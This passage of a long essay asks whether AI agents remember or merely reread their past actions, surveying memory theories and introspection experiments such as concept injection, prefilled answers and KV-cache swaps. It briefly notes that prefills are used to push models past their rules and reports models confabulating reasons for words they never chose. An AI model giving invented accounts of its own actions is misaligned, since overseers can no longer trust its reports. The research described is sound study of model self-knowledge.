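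A record kept outside the network can still be about internal states. In 1995, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed that robots keep "a journal of physical and intellectual events" so that they could refer to their past beliefs and actions. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, found 36 architectures that store information about their own past processing. Their example is a household robot that plans to hang laundry outside because the forecast is good. If the forecast changes, the robot can use its record of how it made the plan to work out which decisions to revise. Smith's agent had no record of why it chose four cartons. With one, it could have reported its reason accurately even in a new session, although on Martin and Deutscher's theory it would still be reading about that reason.

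Researchers have also started to study how models use their current input as a kind of episodic memory. *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that reinstating the context in which something appeared is central to how models track the order of events in a text. This resembles episodic memory in how the model retrieves information, but the resemblance doesn't distinguish a kept cache from a rebuilt one, or the model's own actions from events it has only read about.

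### What each theory implies

The table applies both theories to seven situations in which someone asks an agent about the egg order. The theories are about people, so applying them to agents is an extrapolation. The table assumes that the agent's account is accurate and that the agent uses the information it has. "Reliable" means that the process that produced the account usually gets such things right, which may be true for what an agent did but not for why it did it.

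| What the model has | Causal theory | Simulation theory |
|---|---|---|
| Its original cache | It remembers if its answer draws on states from the purchase, because those states came from the act and have lasted. | It remembers if the process is reliable. Surviving states aren't required. |
| A cache rebuilt by the same weights | It doesn't remember its unwritten reasons, because the new states don't come from the old ones. It remembers what the text records only if text can carry a trace. | Same as for the original cache, because the process and its input are the same. |
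| A cache rebuilt by updated weights | Same as above, except that the new states may not even match the old ones. | It remembers if it is reliable about what the earlier version did, and if the purchase belongs to its own past. |
| Only a summary | It has relearned what happened, unless it kept cache entries that it computed while the original text was visible. | It remembers if the summary and its use of it are reliable. Under the internality condition, it must also add some content of its own. |
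| A memory file in a new session | It has relearned what happened, as if from a diary, unless the file is part of the agent. | Same as for a summary, if the earlier session belongs to its own past. |
| A log of another model's purchase | It doesn't remember, because none of its states come from the act. | It doesn't remember if the event must belong to its own past. Michaelian's 2024 version drops this requirement, so it remembers if it is reliable. |
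| Weights trained on the log | It has relearned what happened, because the change in its weights came from the log. Theories on which many events share a trace have trouble ruling this out as remembering. | It remembers if the training made it reliable about this event, and if the event belongs to its own past. |

The theories disagree most clearly about the rebuilt cache. If the server discarded the old vectors and recomputed them, a causal theorist may deny that the agent remembers its unwritten reasons, while a simulation theorist would see no relevant difference. On services that process the model's last reply again as new input, an agent might remember part of a conversation and have only a re-creation of the rest, and neither the agent nor the user could tell which was which.

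If a service gave the original cache to a model with updated weights, the old vectors might not have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues tried transferring caches directly between related models and concluded that similar states don't guarantee the same answers. In that case, a causal theorist could say that a trace has survived but the new model can't use it properly.

Training on a log is the hardest case to classify because it puts information in the weights, which are as internal as anything in the model. It also resembles replay in the brain. Boyle and Blomkvist explain that the hippocampus is thought to replay patterns of activity during sleep or rest, which helps move memories into long-term storage. This inspired experience replay, a method for training AI systems. An early example, DQN, learned to play Atari games partly by training on randomly chosen episodes from its own past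 play. Perhaps training on a log can preserve a model's memory much as replay is thought to preserve a person's.

The comparison depends on what the system replays. The hippocampus reactivates patterns that the experience itself left behind, whereas a log contains words and commands. During training, the model processes this text anew, and that processing changes its weights. So if the log was only a diary, training on it amounts to memorizing the diary. The weights also combine the log's effects with those of a huge amount of other text. Langland-Hassan thinks a certain kind of belief connects a recollection to one event. A trained model could acquire such a belief, for example that it once bought 72 eggs, but this belief too would come from the log.

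Several of the verdicts in the table depend on what counts as part of the agent. If the agent is only its weights, nothing inside it changes when it buys eggs, so even the cache is external. If it is the weights and the cache, a kept cache is internal but a memory file is external. If it also includes the software and files around the model, reading the memory file could count as retrieval. Whose past an event belongs to is just as unsettled. The same weights may run thousands of conversations at once, and if all of them belong to the model's past, an agent that reads a log from another customer's session is reading about its own past.

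If the agent is defined to include its transcript or memory file, a causal theorist might accept that text as a trace of what the agent did. But this wider definition doesn't recover any reasons the agent left unwritten. However the agent is defined, a rebuilt cache contains new states that match the old ones, and no part of the system has kept the old states.

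## First-person knowledge and reading the record

Whether someone remembers an action is a separate question from whether they know about it first-personally, in a way that other people can't. An agent could meet every condition for remembering the egg order and still know about it only in the way Smith does.

Suppose a woman glances at a shop's security screen, sees someone putting the wrong coffee in a basket, and then realizes she is watching herself. She may remember the scene for years because her experience of it left a memory trace. But any customer who saw the screen could remember the same thing, and she can't learn from that memory why she picked that coffee. Now suppose a man avoids a certain garage because it once overcharged him. He can't recall the bill or the moment he decided not to go back, but he still knows his reason without having to infer it from where he takes his car.

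### Knowing what one is doing

In *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argues that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing themselves, much as they know the position of their limbs. Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, thinks readers have paid too much attention to the absence of observation and too little to Anscombe's claim that such knowledge is practical, or "the cause of what it understands". In Schwenkler's example, Vashti moves her hand to crack an egg, cracks the egg to make a soufflé, and makes the soufflé for her daughter's breakfast. An observer could work out this order of means and ends by watching, but Vashti's understanding of it is what makes her movements a case of preparing breakfast.

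Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, explains Anscombe's own example, which is about shopping. A shopper fills a basket from a shopping list while a detective follows and lists what is in the basket. When a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but the shopper changes what is in the basket.

An agent that knew what it was doing the way Anscombe's shopper does would have noticed that eggs weren't on Smith's list and taken them out before checkout. When Smith asked about the eggs later, the agent was in the detective's position and could only revise its account.

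Anscombe's view may be too strong even for people. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who is intentionally making a stack of legible carbon copies without knowing that he is succeeding. Schwenkler accepts that people can be ignorant of or mistaken about what they are intentionally doing, and that their knowledge of it can depend on perception. The knowledge is practical because of its role in guiding the action. So an agent might have practical knowledge of its shopping even if it has to reread its cart, as long as it rereads the cart to decide what to add next and not only to answer a question about it.

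### Keeping a reason, or finding evidence of one

Anscombe's account is about actions in progress. To explain an earlier action first-personally, a person also needs some way of keeping the reason they had. The philosopher Tyler Burge describes a kind of memory that could do this. He calls it purely preservative memory, and it just holds a thought for later use, together with whatever justified it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains that Burge distinguishes it from memory for events and memory for facts.

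For example, someone may prove a result in the morning and use it in a longer proof that afternoon. They use it without first arguing that they seem to remember proving it, that their memory is usually good, and that the result is therefore probably true. Burge thinks reasoning over time would be impossible otherwise, because people would have to justify each step again whenever they relied on it. They can skip this only if they treat the earlier step as their own. One might object that human memory reconstructs what it stores, so the result they remember may have changed since the morning, and a careful person would want evidence that it hasn't.

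Suppose again that the agent wrote "this is a large household, so four cartons" in its hidden reasoning before it ordered. While it was placing the order, that sentence worked much like a preserved step in a proof. When Smith asks about the eggs, the agent might restate the step as its own or treat the sentence as evidence of what it had been thinking, and its answer could be the same either way.

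Burge's account of error suggests one difference between first-person knowledge and reading the record. People whose eyes work properly can still misjudge a color in misleading light. Burge calls this brute error, and argues that the most authoritative kind of self-knowledge is immune to it, so that people go wrong only if they misuse an ability or it malfunctions. An agent that learns its reason from the transcript lacks this immunity. If someone had edited the sentence stating the reason, the agent would report the wrong reason even though nothing in the agent had malfunctioned.

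### Learning about oneself as others do

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle denied that people have any special method for learning about themselves. He wrote in 1949 that the methods people use for themselves and for others "are much the same" (quoted in the encyclopedia entry *self knowledge*). The MIT seminar notes *The Rylean Theory Theory, or Inferentialism* (2015) explain that people's inferences about themselves are often fast and unconscious, so they may not notice making them. People also have extra evidence about themselves because they can follow their own silent speech.

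Hidden reasoning is like silent speech that a server can store. An agent that can read its own hidden reasoning may explain a purchase better than Smith can, but only because it has more text to read. Smith might do just as well if he could read the same reasoning.

The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed a more limited view, self-perception theory, in which people infer their attitudes from their behavior only when their internal cues are weak or unclear. Greenwald (1975) compares this with cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people change their attitudes to relieve a conflict between what they think and what they did. The two theories make opposite predictions about the effect of reminding people of their original attitude. Dissonance theory predicts more attitude change because the conflict becomes more obvious, while self-perception theory predicts less because people have less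 need to infer what they think.

If models are at all like this, the same model might consult an earlier state when that state is clear and otherwise read the record. An experiment on one kind of question would then provide little evidence about other kinds.

### What researchers require of a model

Introspection is supposed to be a way of learning only about one's own mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* points out that people can also learn about their own minds from a textbook, a mirror or a brain scan, but these methods work for other people's minds too. Philosophers have no agreed definition of introspection, and researchers who study language models have proposed several.

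The egg order can serve as a test case. The agent can see in its transcript that it called a tool to order four cartons. Suppose it tells Smith that it ordered four because it thought the household was large. Suppose also that this explanation is true, meaning that its activations represented a large household just before it wrote the "4", and that without that representation it would have ordered one carton.

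Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They asked one of Google's Gemini models to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Its description included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They conclude that the model was probably imitating what human writers say.

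They reach a different verdict on sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. If the model gives each possible token $i$ a score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the software selects that token with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, the likelier one has a probability of 0.98 at a temperature of 0.5, but only 0.73 at 2. Comșa and Shanahan asked another Gemini model to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals on Earth and answered "low". At 1.5, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "high". The temperature affected the sentence, which affected the answer, so they count this as a minimal case of introspection. They chose these examples to illustrate the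 definition, and note that the model's judgments were not always accurate.

By this standard, the agent could introspect just by looking at the "4" and guessing that it had assumed a large household, because its earlier state led to the "4", which led to its answer. But Comșa and Shanahan point out that any model could receive another's conversation and carry on as if it had been there. They worry that a report about an earlier turn may therefore not come from a single entity, which is why they asked for the sentence and the judgment in one response. Smith's question came in a later turn, so the agent's answer might not count as introspection.

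Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too easy to satisfy. If someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes up, she can accurately report that she has a fever. The fever helped cause her report, but she hasn't introspected. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could by any method that uses the same amount of computation or less.

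They then repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game). The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real temperature was. In a second test, models judged the temperature of sentences that they or other models had written at clearly low or high temperatures. Their judgments of their own sentences were no better than chance, and no better than other models' judgments.

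This is good evidence that the models couldn't report their temperature, but weaker evidence that they lack privileged access in general. No method beat chance, so the models had no successful outside method to match. Temperature is also an odd thing to expect a model to detect, because the software applies it after the model has computed its scores. It can affect later activations only through the tokens it helps select. A model might detect that its text contains tokens it had given low probability, but anyone with its weights could measure that too.

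*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) limits the outside observer's information rather than its computation. It defines a model as having strict privileged access to something if the model can reliably work it out from what its internal states encode, but an observer who sees only the model's input and output can't. Some limit on the observer is necessary because anyone with the weights and the full transcript can normally reconstruct the agent's states.

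The outsider also has to be a different model for the comparison to be informative, because no agent could outperform an exact copy of itself reading the same transcript.

**An internal route.** Lindsey requires four things of a model's description of its state:

- *Accuracy*: the description is correct.
- *Grounding*: it would have been different if the state had been different. A model that calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to is accurate but not grounded.
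- *Internality*: the state's influence on the description doesn't pass through text the model has already written.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers the fact about its own state before or while reporting it, instead of simply putting the state into words.

To explain the last requirement, Lindsey imagines asking a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to say "love". The model might begin with the usual "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the push. Asking whether it notices any unexpected thoughts is a better test, because a push toward "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes".

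The egg explanation could fail in the same way. If a representation of a large household is still active, the agent may start a sentence with "I ordered four because of the" and finish it with "large household", without ever having represented the household's size as its reason. The explanation would also fail if the agent got the reason from its own written reasoning, since the model sampled that text. The answer could still be true and useful to Smith.

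Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, require only accuracy and grounding. They test for grounding by checking whether a model uses the same internal components to make a decision and to report on it. They found more overlap in models whose reports were accurate.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) combines privileged access with second-order computation, which requires the model's report to come from a representation of another of its representations. The paper compares this to reflection in some programming languages. All programs use values stored in memory, but a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Similarly, a model uses its hidden states for everything it does, including judging whether a review is positive, and that use alone is not considered introspection.

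Accurate self-reports can't establish that a model performs second-order computation. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything as a state of its own. Requiring second-order computation is a demanding standard, and they accept that models could qualify more easily on other views of self-knowledge, such as inference-based ones.

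The table applies the criteria to three ways in which the agent might have reached its true explanation.

| | It infers the reason from the "4" | It re-derives the reason | It consults its state from the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | Introspection | Doubtful, because the earlier state didn't produce the answer | Introspection |
| Song and colleagues | Not introspection, because another model could do the same as cheaply | Introspection, if having the same weights makes it more reliable than an outsider | Introspection, if this makes it more reliable than an outsider |
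| Lindsey | Not introspection, because the route passes through its output | Not introspection, because a different earlier state wouldn't change the answer | Introspection, if it also registers the state as its own |
| Singh and colleagues | Not introspection, because the text is enough | Privileged access at most | Introspection, if it also represents the state as a state |

The middle column matters most for telling recall from inference. A model that re-derives its reasons can have an advantage over every outsider because it has the weights that produced the choice. Such an advantage would show that the agent is doing more than reading the record as a stranger could, but it wouldn't show that the agent is using anything retained from the purchase.

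### Giving another model the same transcript

These definitions suggest a control. Researchers take a set of actions whose causes they know, perhaps because they changed one detail of the input and saw the action change. They ask the model that acted to explain each action, then ask a different model to explain the same actions from the same transcript. If one model's input includes the hidden reasoning, the other's must too.

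Researchers rarely run this comparison in full. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and finds that only one, the temperature study by Song, Lederman and colleagues, had a truly independent observer read the model's visible output.

The outsider can also be much simpler than a language model. In an earlier experiment, models read a claim that contradicted a fact they knew, such as that the capital of France is Rome. They then had to predict a label that researchers had computed from their activations, showing how strongly they held to the original fact. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the initial vectors for the two names, "France" and "Rome". It predicted the labels with 50% accuracy for Llama-3-70B and 57% for Gemma-3-27B, compared with 46% and 48% for the models themselves. So even a label that comes from a model's internal states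 may be predictable from the input.

Suppose the agent correctly explains 70 of 100 purchases, and a different model reading the same transcripts also gets 70 right. Smith would then have no reason to trust the agent's explanations more than the other model's. But the equal scores wouldn't show that the agent got its answers from the text. Someone who remembers a party and someone who has read a good diary entry about it may answer the same questions equally well. The other model might also match the agent by reasoning better, even if the agent remembers things that aren't in the transcripts.

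A tie can also hide a small advantage. With 100 purchases and accuracy of about 70%, the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is about 6.5 percentage points, so the experiment could easily miss a real advantage of 5 points. Comparing both models' explanations of the same purchases case by case would usually reduce this error.

The agent could win for several reasons. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character or whether a number would be even. They then trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, to predict the same kinds of features of Llama's answers. On new sets of prompts, Llama's predictions about itself were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's. When they changed a model's behavior with further training, its predictions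 also shifted toward the new behavior, although they hadn't trained it to predict that behavior.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a feature of its own answer by internally simulating the answer and then identifying that feature. The model would then be deriving the answer again rather than recalling it.

Another explanation is similarity. A model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so its general sense of what a good answer looks like tends to fit its own behavior best. Similarly, a woman may guess her twin sister's lunch order better than a friend can because she would order the same thing herself, even though she has no access to her sister's mind.

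Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to separate similarity from access. For pairs of nearly identical sentences, they measured which one a model considered more probable and by how much:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and calculated its preference from the probabilities of its possible answers. If a model can introspect, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a nearly identical model. They tested 21 models, including some that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

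Stated preferences matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. But once the researchers accounted for similarity, models had no extra advantage in matching their own probabilities. A second experiment, about which word should come next, gave the same result. This weakens the case for access in Binder and colleagues' study, where the outsider was a very different model. It doesn't refute that case, because Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and Song, Mahowald and Hu did not. As *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) emphasizes, the conclusion that models can't introspect about language also rests on not finding an effect. There wasn't much agreement to explain in the sentence experiment, where the correlation between stated preferences and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even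 within one model.

The best outsider for the egg order would therefore be a close relative of the agent, such as a model from the same developer with slightly different training. If the agent explained its purchases much better than this relative did, similarity would be a less likely explanation, but the agent could still be re-deriving its reasons.

To rule out re-derivation, researchers need cases in which the transcript is the same but the earlier states were different. Anyone relying on the text alone, including the agent, would have no basis for explaining these cases differently. They rarely arise in normal use, so researchers have to create them. For example, *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changes a model's activations without changing its visible input, and asks for a report before the model has written anything that could reveal the change.

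## Experiments on whether models consult their earlier states

Lindsey changed models' earlier states without changing the text, then asked the models whether an odd action they had taken was intentional.

### A word the model didn't choose

Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked what word they thought about when they read it. Lindsey then prefilled the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked in the next message, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The models typically replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

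A model could get this right either by working out again what it would have said or by consulting a prediction it had computed before "bread" appeared. Normally both methods give the same answer.

Lindsey used concept injection to distinguish recall from inference. He computed a vector for "bread" by taking the model's activations just before it answered a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average for 100 other words. He then added this vector to the activations at the sentence's tokens, so that the model's earlier states represented "bread" even though the sentence was unrelated to it. A model that worked only from the words would still call the answer an accident, but one that consulted its earlier states might accept "bread" as its own.

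Lindsey tried this with 50 random pairs of a sentence and a forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the forced word significantly less often when Lindsey had injected the matching concept into its earlier states. Lindsey also injected the concept of another random word, to check that the effect didn't come from just any disturbance to the model. Injecting the matching concept after the forced word, at the tokens of the question about whether the model had meant it, had no similar effect, so representing "bread" while answering wasn't enough. The effect was largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many other Claude models.

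The injection might have worked by making the model misread the sentence. In a related experiment, Lindsey injected a concept at a sentence's tokens and asked the model either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models did both tasks much better than chance, so they could retrieve the sentence's words and the injected concept separately from the same positions.

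These results are hard to explain if the model judges the forced word from the text alone, but they don't show that it consulted a fully formed intention. The injection changed the states at the sentence's tokens, and a model working out afresh what the sentence suggests would also use those changed states. The effect was strongest slightly past the middle of the model's layers, which suggests that the model used something more processed than the bare words, but it is unclear how close that was to a choice.

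Lindsey suggests that attention heads could make the comparison. The query would represent the word that appeared in the model's turn, and a key from an earlier position would represent the word the model had been about to produce. A high attention score would mean that the two words match. The comparison would be useful outside the laboratory, because people often use prefills to get a model to break its rules.

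When Opus 4.1 accepted a forced word, it also made up a reason the word had come to mind. In one example, it confidently gave a plausible reason. In the "bread" example, it began to explain the connection, recognized that its explanation was bizarre, and backed away from it. Neither explanation could have been right, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the concept.

A single reply can therefore combine a claim that depends on an earlier state with a reason that the model invents for it. If the shopping agent said that it meant to order four cartons because the household was large, the stated intention might draw on its state at the time even if the reason did not. A claim that depends on an earlier state can also be false, as it was in Lindsey's experiment, where the model had never chosen "bread".

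### Settling on a topic in advance

This test required Lindsey to plant an intention in the model. Asvin G. and Lindsey looked for intentions that models form by themselves. They used eight open-ended prompts, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and collected 50 answers to each from two versions of Llama-3.1-70B. The base version was trained only to predict text, while the instruct version had further training to act as an assistant. On all eight prompts, the instruct version gave its most common topic more often than the base version did, and its answers covered fewer topics.

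As with the secret number, the weights and the prompt can more or less settle the choice before the model writes anything.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also measured how certain models are about each next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_v$, the entropy of the prediction is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.997 and 0.003 give an entropy of about 0.02 nats, and six equally likely tokens give about 1.8. The instruct version of Llama had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on ordinary web text.

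Some of this difference comes from the chat format, since models are more certain in the assistant's turn than in the user's, but authorship also matters. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five models from different developers answer the same 20 questions, then measured each model's entropy as it read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers, so the result can't be due to one model writing unusually predictable text. The effect was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights and largest in those with about 70 billion. Another model, OLMo-3, didn't show the effect in its base version but did after the first stage of assistant training.

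Surprise explains part of this. The surprise of a token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it. A model's own text usually contains few surprising tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey found directions in Llama's activations that track surprise. Pushing the activations toward higher surprise raised the entropy of the next prediction, and pushing them toward lower surprise reduced it.

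A prefill on an unplanned topic had a similar effect. The researchers started Llama's answer with "Haggis is" after either the open question about food or a request to describe haggis. In this domain and the other seven, the instruct version was less certain over the next few hundred tokens when the question had been open. The base version showed the reverse, perhaps because the prefill narrowed a wide choice.

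So a model can react to words it didn't choose even when nobody asks about them. But this reaction isn't an account of what happened, and the model might not use it when someone does ask.

### Replacing the cache at the user's words

Asvin G. and Lindsey therefore asked the instruct version of Llama directly whether researchers had written the beginning of its answer, and told it that the chance was 50%. It had to answer the question, examine its answer, and give a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled".

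Before the verdict, the researchers replaced part of the KV cache. They had paired each open prompt with another that had the same number of tokens, such as a request to describe haggis, so they could replace the keys and values the model had computed for the user's words in one prompt with those from the other. The text of the conversation and the cache entries for the model's own answer stayed the same.

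They did this in two directions:

- *Causing a false alarm.* Llama chose a food freely and would normally have said, correctly, that its answer wasn't prefilled. With the cache entries from the haggis request, it said that it was. This worked in all eight domains for at least one choice of when to make the replacement.
- *Hiding a real prefill.* The researchers started the answer to the open question with "Haggis is". Llama normally detected this, but with the entries from the haggis request it no longer did. They tested the five domains in which short prefills reliably triggered detection, and the replacement suppressed it in all five. The probability of a "prefilled" verdict had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell below 0.01 in four domains and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

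The replacement could change the verdict even when the researchers waited until Llama had finished its answer and was about to examine it. By then, the states for the answer already reflected the original entries. Llama therefore seems to compare its answer with the states at the user's words when it has to give a verdict. If it had decided while writing whether the opening was its own, and later just reported that decision, such a late replacement should have made little difference. Llama may also make an earlier comparison, but a later one can override it.

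Surprise doesn't seem to play a part in the verdict. The researchers split the effect of the replacement into a component along the directions that track surprise and entropy, and the remainder. The first component alone left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder alone had the full effect. Llama's reaction to unexpected text and its answer to a question about that text therefore appear to depend on different mechanisms.

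Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret the states at the user's words as storing what the model intended to write about, but those states also represent what the user asked for. After the replacement, the cache is the same as if the user had asked for a description of haggis. Whether or not the model had stored a plan, an answer about pizza would then look wrong because it doesn't fit the request, and "Haggis is" would look right because that is how the model would begin its answer. Llama might be consulting an earlier intention, or it might be using the altered request to work out what it would have written.

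Detection without any replacement is harder to explain by the request alone, because haggis is a good answer to a question about an interesting food. Llama must have used something more, such as its preference for another food or its usual way of opening an answer. In a sample transcript, it began with "The concept I've chosen to explain is", which is unlike "Haggis is".

Llama's stated reasons for its verdicts don't settle this. It was instructed to look for changes in style, and in another transcript it justified a correct verdict by calling the first sentence more poetic than its usual tone. But a late replacement can reverse the verdict without changing a word of the answer, so the verdict can't depend on style alone.

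A model may also register a forced action as it happens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method for finding words that a model's activations make it disposed to say, even if it never says them. When someone prefilled an assistant model's response so that it acted against its preferences, the method found the word "BUT" in the model's activations. A model might later consult a signal like this, but finding the signal doesn't show that it does.

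The cache replacement experiments used simple questions and only one model, which is now well behind the best. The researchers don't know how well their findings apply to an agent's transcript, which mixes the agent's own words with web pages and tool results. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models a similar question about their previous turns in a conversation.

### A concept injected one turn earlier

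In other experiments, researchers ask models whether anything has changed inside them. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. However, Lindsey kept injecting the concept while the model answered, so the model may have been reporting its present state rather than a past one.

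*Latent Introspection* separates the injection of a concept from the question about it. The researchers added a concept vector to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while the model built its cache for the first user message and a short, fixed reply. They then removed the vector, added a second message asking whether the model detected an injected thought, and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". The model hadn't written anything under the influence of the vector, so it couldn't infer the injection from its own words, and any difference in that probability had to come from the cache.

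At first there was almost no difference. The probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The researchers then included a document in the prompt, which explained how a cache carries earlier states forward and summarized Lindsey's findings. The probability after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the rate of false alarms rose only to 0.8%. If half the trials contain an injection, this corresponds to an average accuracy of

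$$\frac{39.9\% + 99.2\%}{2} \approx 69.6\%$$

compared with 50% for guessing. The figures are averages over nine concepts and ten versions of each vector.

The explanation didn't have to be accurate, though. When the researchers falsely told the model that they had retrained its weights, the same document raised accuracy to 84%. Accuracy also reached 84% when they used a document of meaningless filler and asked only whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". This suggests that the model couldn't identify what the researchers had done to it. The question about salience is also easier, because a concept that is still active might produce a "yes" even if the model detects nothing about its past.

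The effect of the document varied between models. With the document, Qwen2.5-72B was 88.6% accurate. The document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. A model could therefore give different answers about the same earlier states depending on how a user phrases the question.

The injection might simply have made the model more likely to say "yes". It barely affected questions with obvious answers, such as whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. Random vectors of the same size also had almost no effect. But the injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 percentage points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. In some conditions, the probability shifted more on these questions than on the question about injection.

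Better evidence comes from asking the model which concept the researchers had injected. They gave it a shuffled, numbered list of concepts and estimated its choice from an intermediate layer. With the best prompt, the estimated choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the injected concept, out of a possible $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits for nine equally likely concepts. With that prompt, the estimate was right 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% of the time for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread".

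Both kinds of evidence were strongest a few layers before the end of the model and weakened sharply in the last two or three. *Latent Introspection* suggests that training may have taught the model to deny having such abilities, and cites *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) for a possible mechanism. That study found features in Gemma-3-27B that produce "no" by default, and earlier features that suppress them when something is unusual. Removing directions associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial that it can recall an earlier state may therefore come from training rather than from checking that state.

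### Noticing that something is unusual

Singh and colleagues object that the detection experiments have only two kinds of trials, normal ones and ones with an injection. "My activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on the same trials, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model detected.

The researchers added a condition that pushes the model toward a concept only through the prompt, "You are obsessed with X", without directly altering its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had both done well when choosing between an injection and nothing, but with the same two options they often reported an injection when only the prompt had pushed them. When the researchers added a third option for manipulation through text, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injection, while Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also did well with two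 options and failed with three.

When an agent explains a purchase, the source of an influence often matters more than its existence. Suppose a reminder inserted by the harness made the agent buy eggs. If the agent could sense only that something about the purchase was unusual, it couldn't say whether the cause was the reminder, the photo or its own processing.

Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor what its states contain without knowing where those states came from, so they don't conclude that models lack introspection. Their test changed the activations at the final question rather than in an earlier turn. *Latent Introspection* leaves open whether its delayed signal would pass such a test.

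Lindsey's forced-word experiment is less open to this objection. If the model had merely detected something unusual, an injection should have made it more likely to disown the forced word, but injecting the matching concept made it less likely to. The injection may still have just made "bread" look probable in that context, a simpler explanation that doesn't require the model to represent any intention of its own.

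In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examine what models can report about a change they detect. They repeated Lindsey's detection experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection on up to 54% of trials, but it named the right concept on at most 14%. Neither model reported an injection when there wasn't one.

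The models often gave the same wrong answer. Of the 4,733 wrong concepts that Qwen named, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21%. Excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts that Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes should have been related to it. For example, a model injected with "ocean" should have guessed "river" more often than "apple".

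Detecting an injected concept also differed from naming it in other ways. Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into an answer, while correct ones came later, after as many as 43 words on average for one injection layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection at the end of the user's message, Qwen detected it about as often as before. But if they had injected the concept in the later layers, Qwen mentioned it much less often. So the cache was enough for detection, but naming the concept often depended on the vector staying active and steering the answer toward it.

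These models also said "yes" to other strange questions. Under one injection setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald base their case for introspection on other layers, where Qwen reported its own injections more often than it made any of these other claims.

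They also question what the list experiment in *Latent Introspection* shows. The cache clearly retained information about which concept the researchers had injected, but an earlier state can influence an answer without the model recognizing it as an earlier state, just as a person can hum a tune without remembering that they heard it on the radio. *Latent Introspection* acknowledges this limit.

On a causal theory, this influence might still count as remembering, as Martin and Deutscher's painter remembers the farm. But it would be of little use for explaining an action. An agent that detected something odd about the egg order and then defaulted to a typical reason would be doing what Qwen did when it said "apple".

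### Finding where the change was

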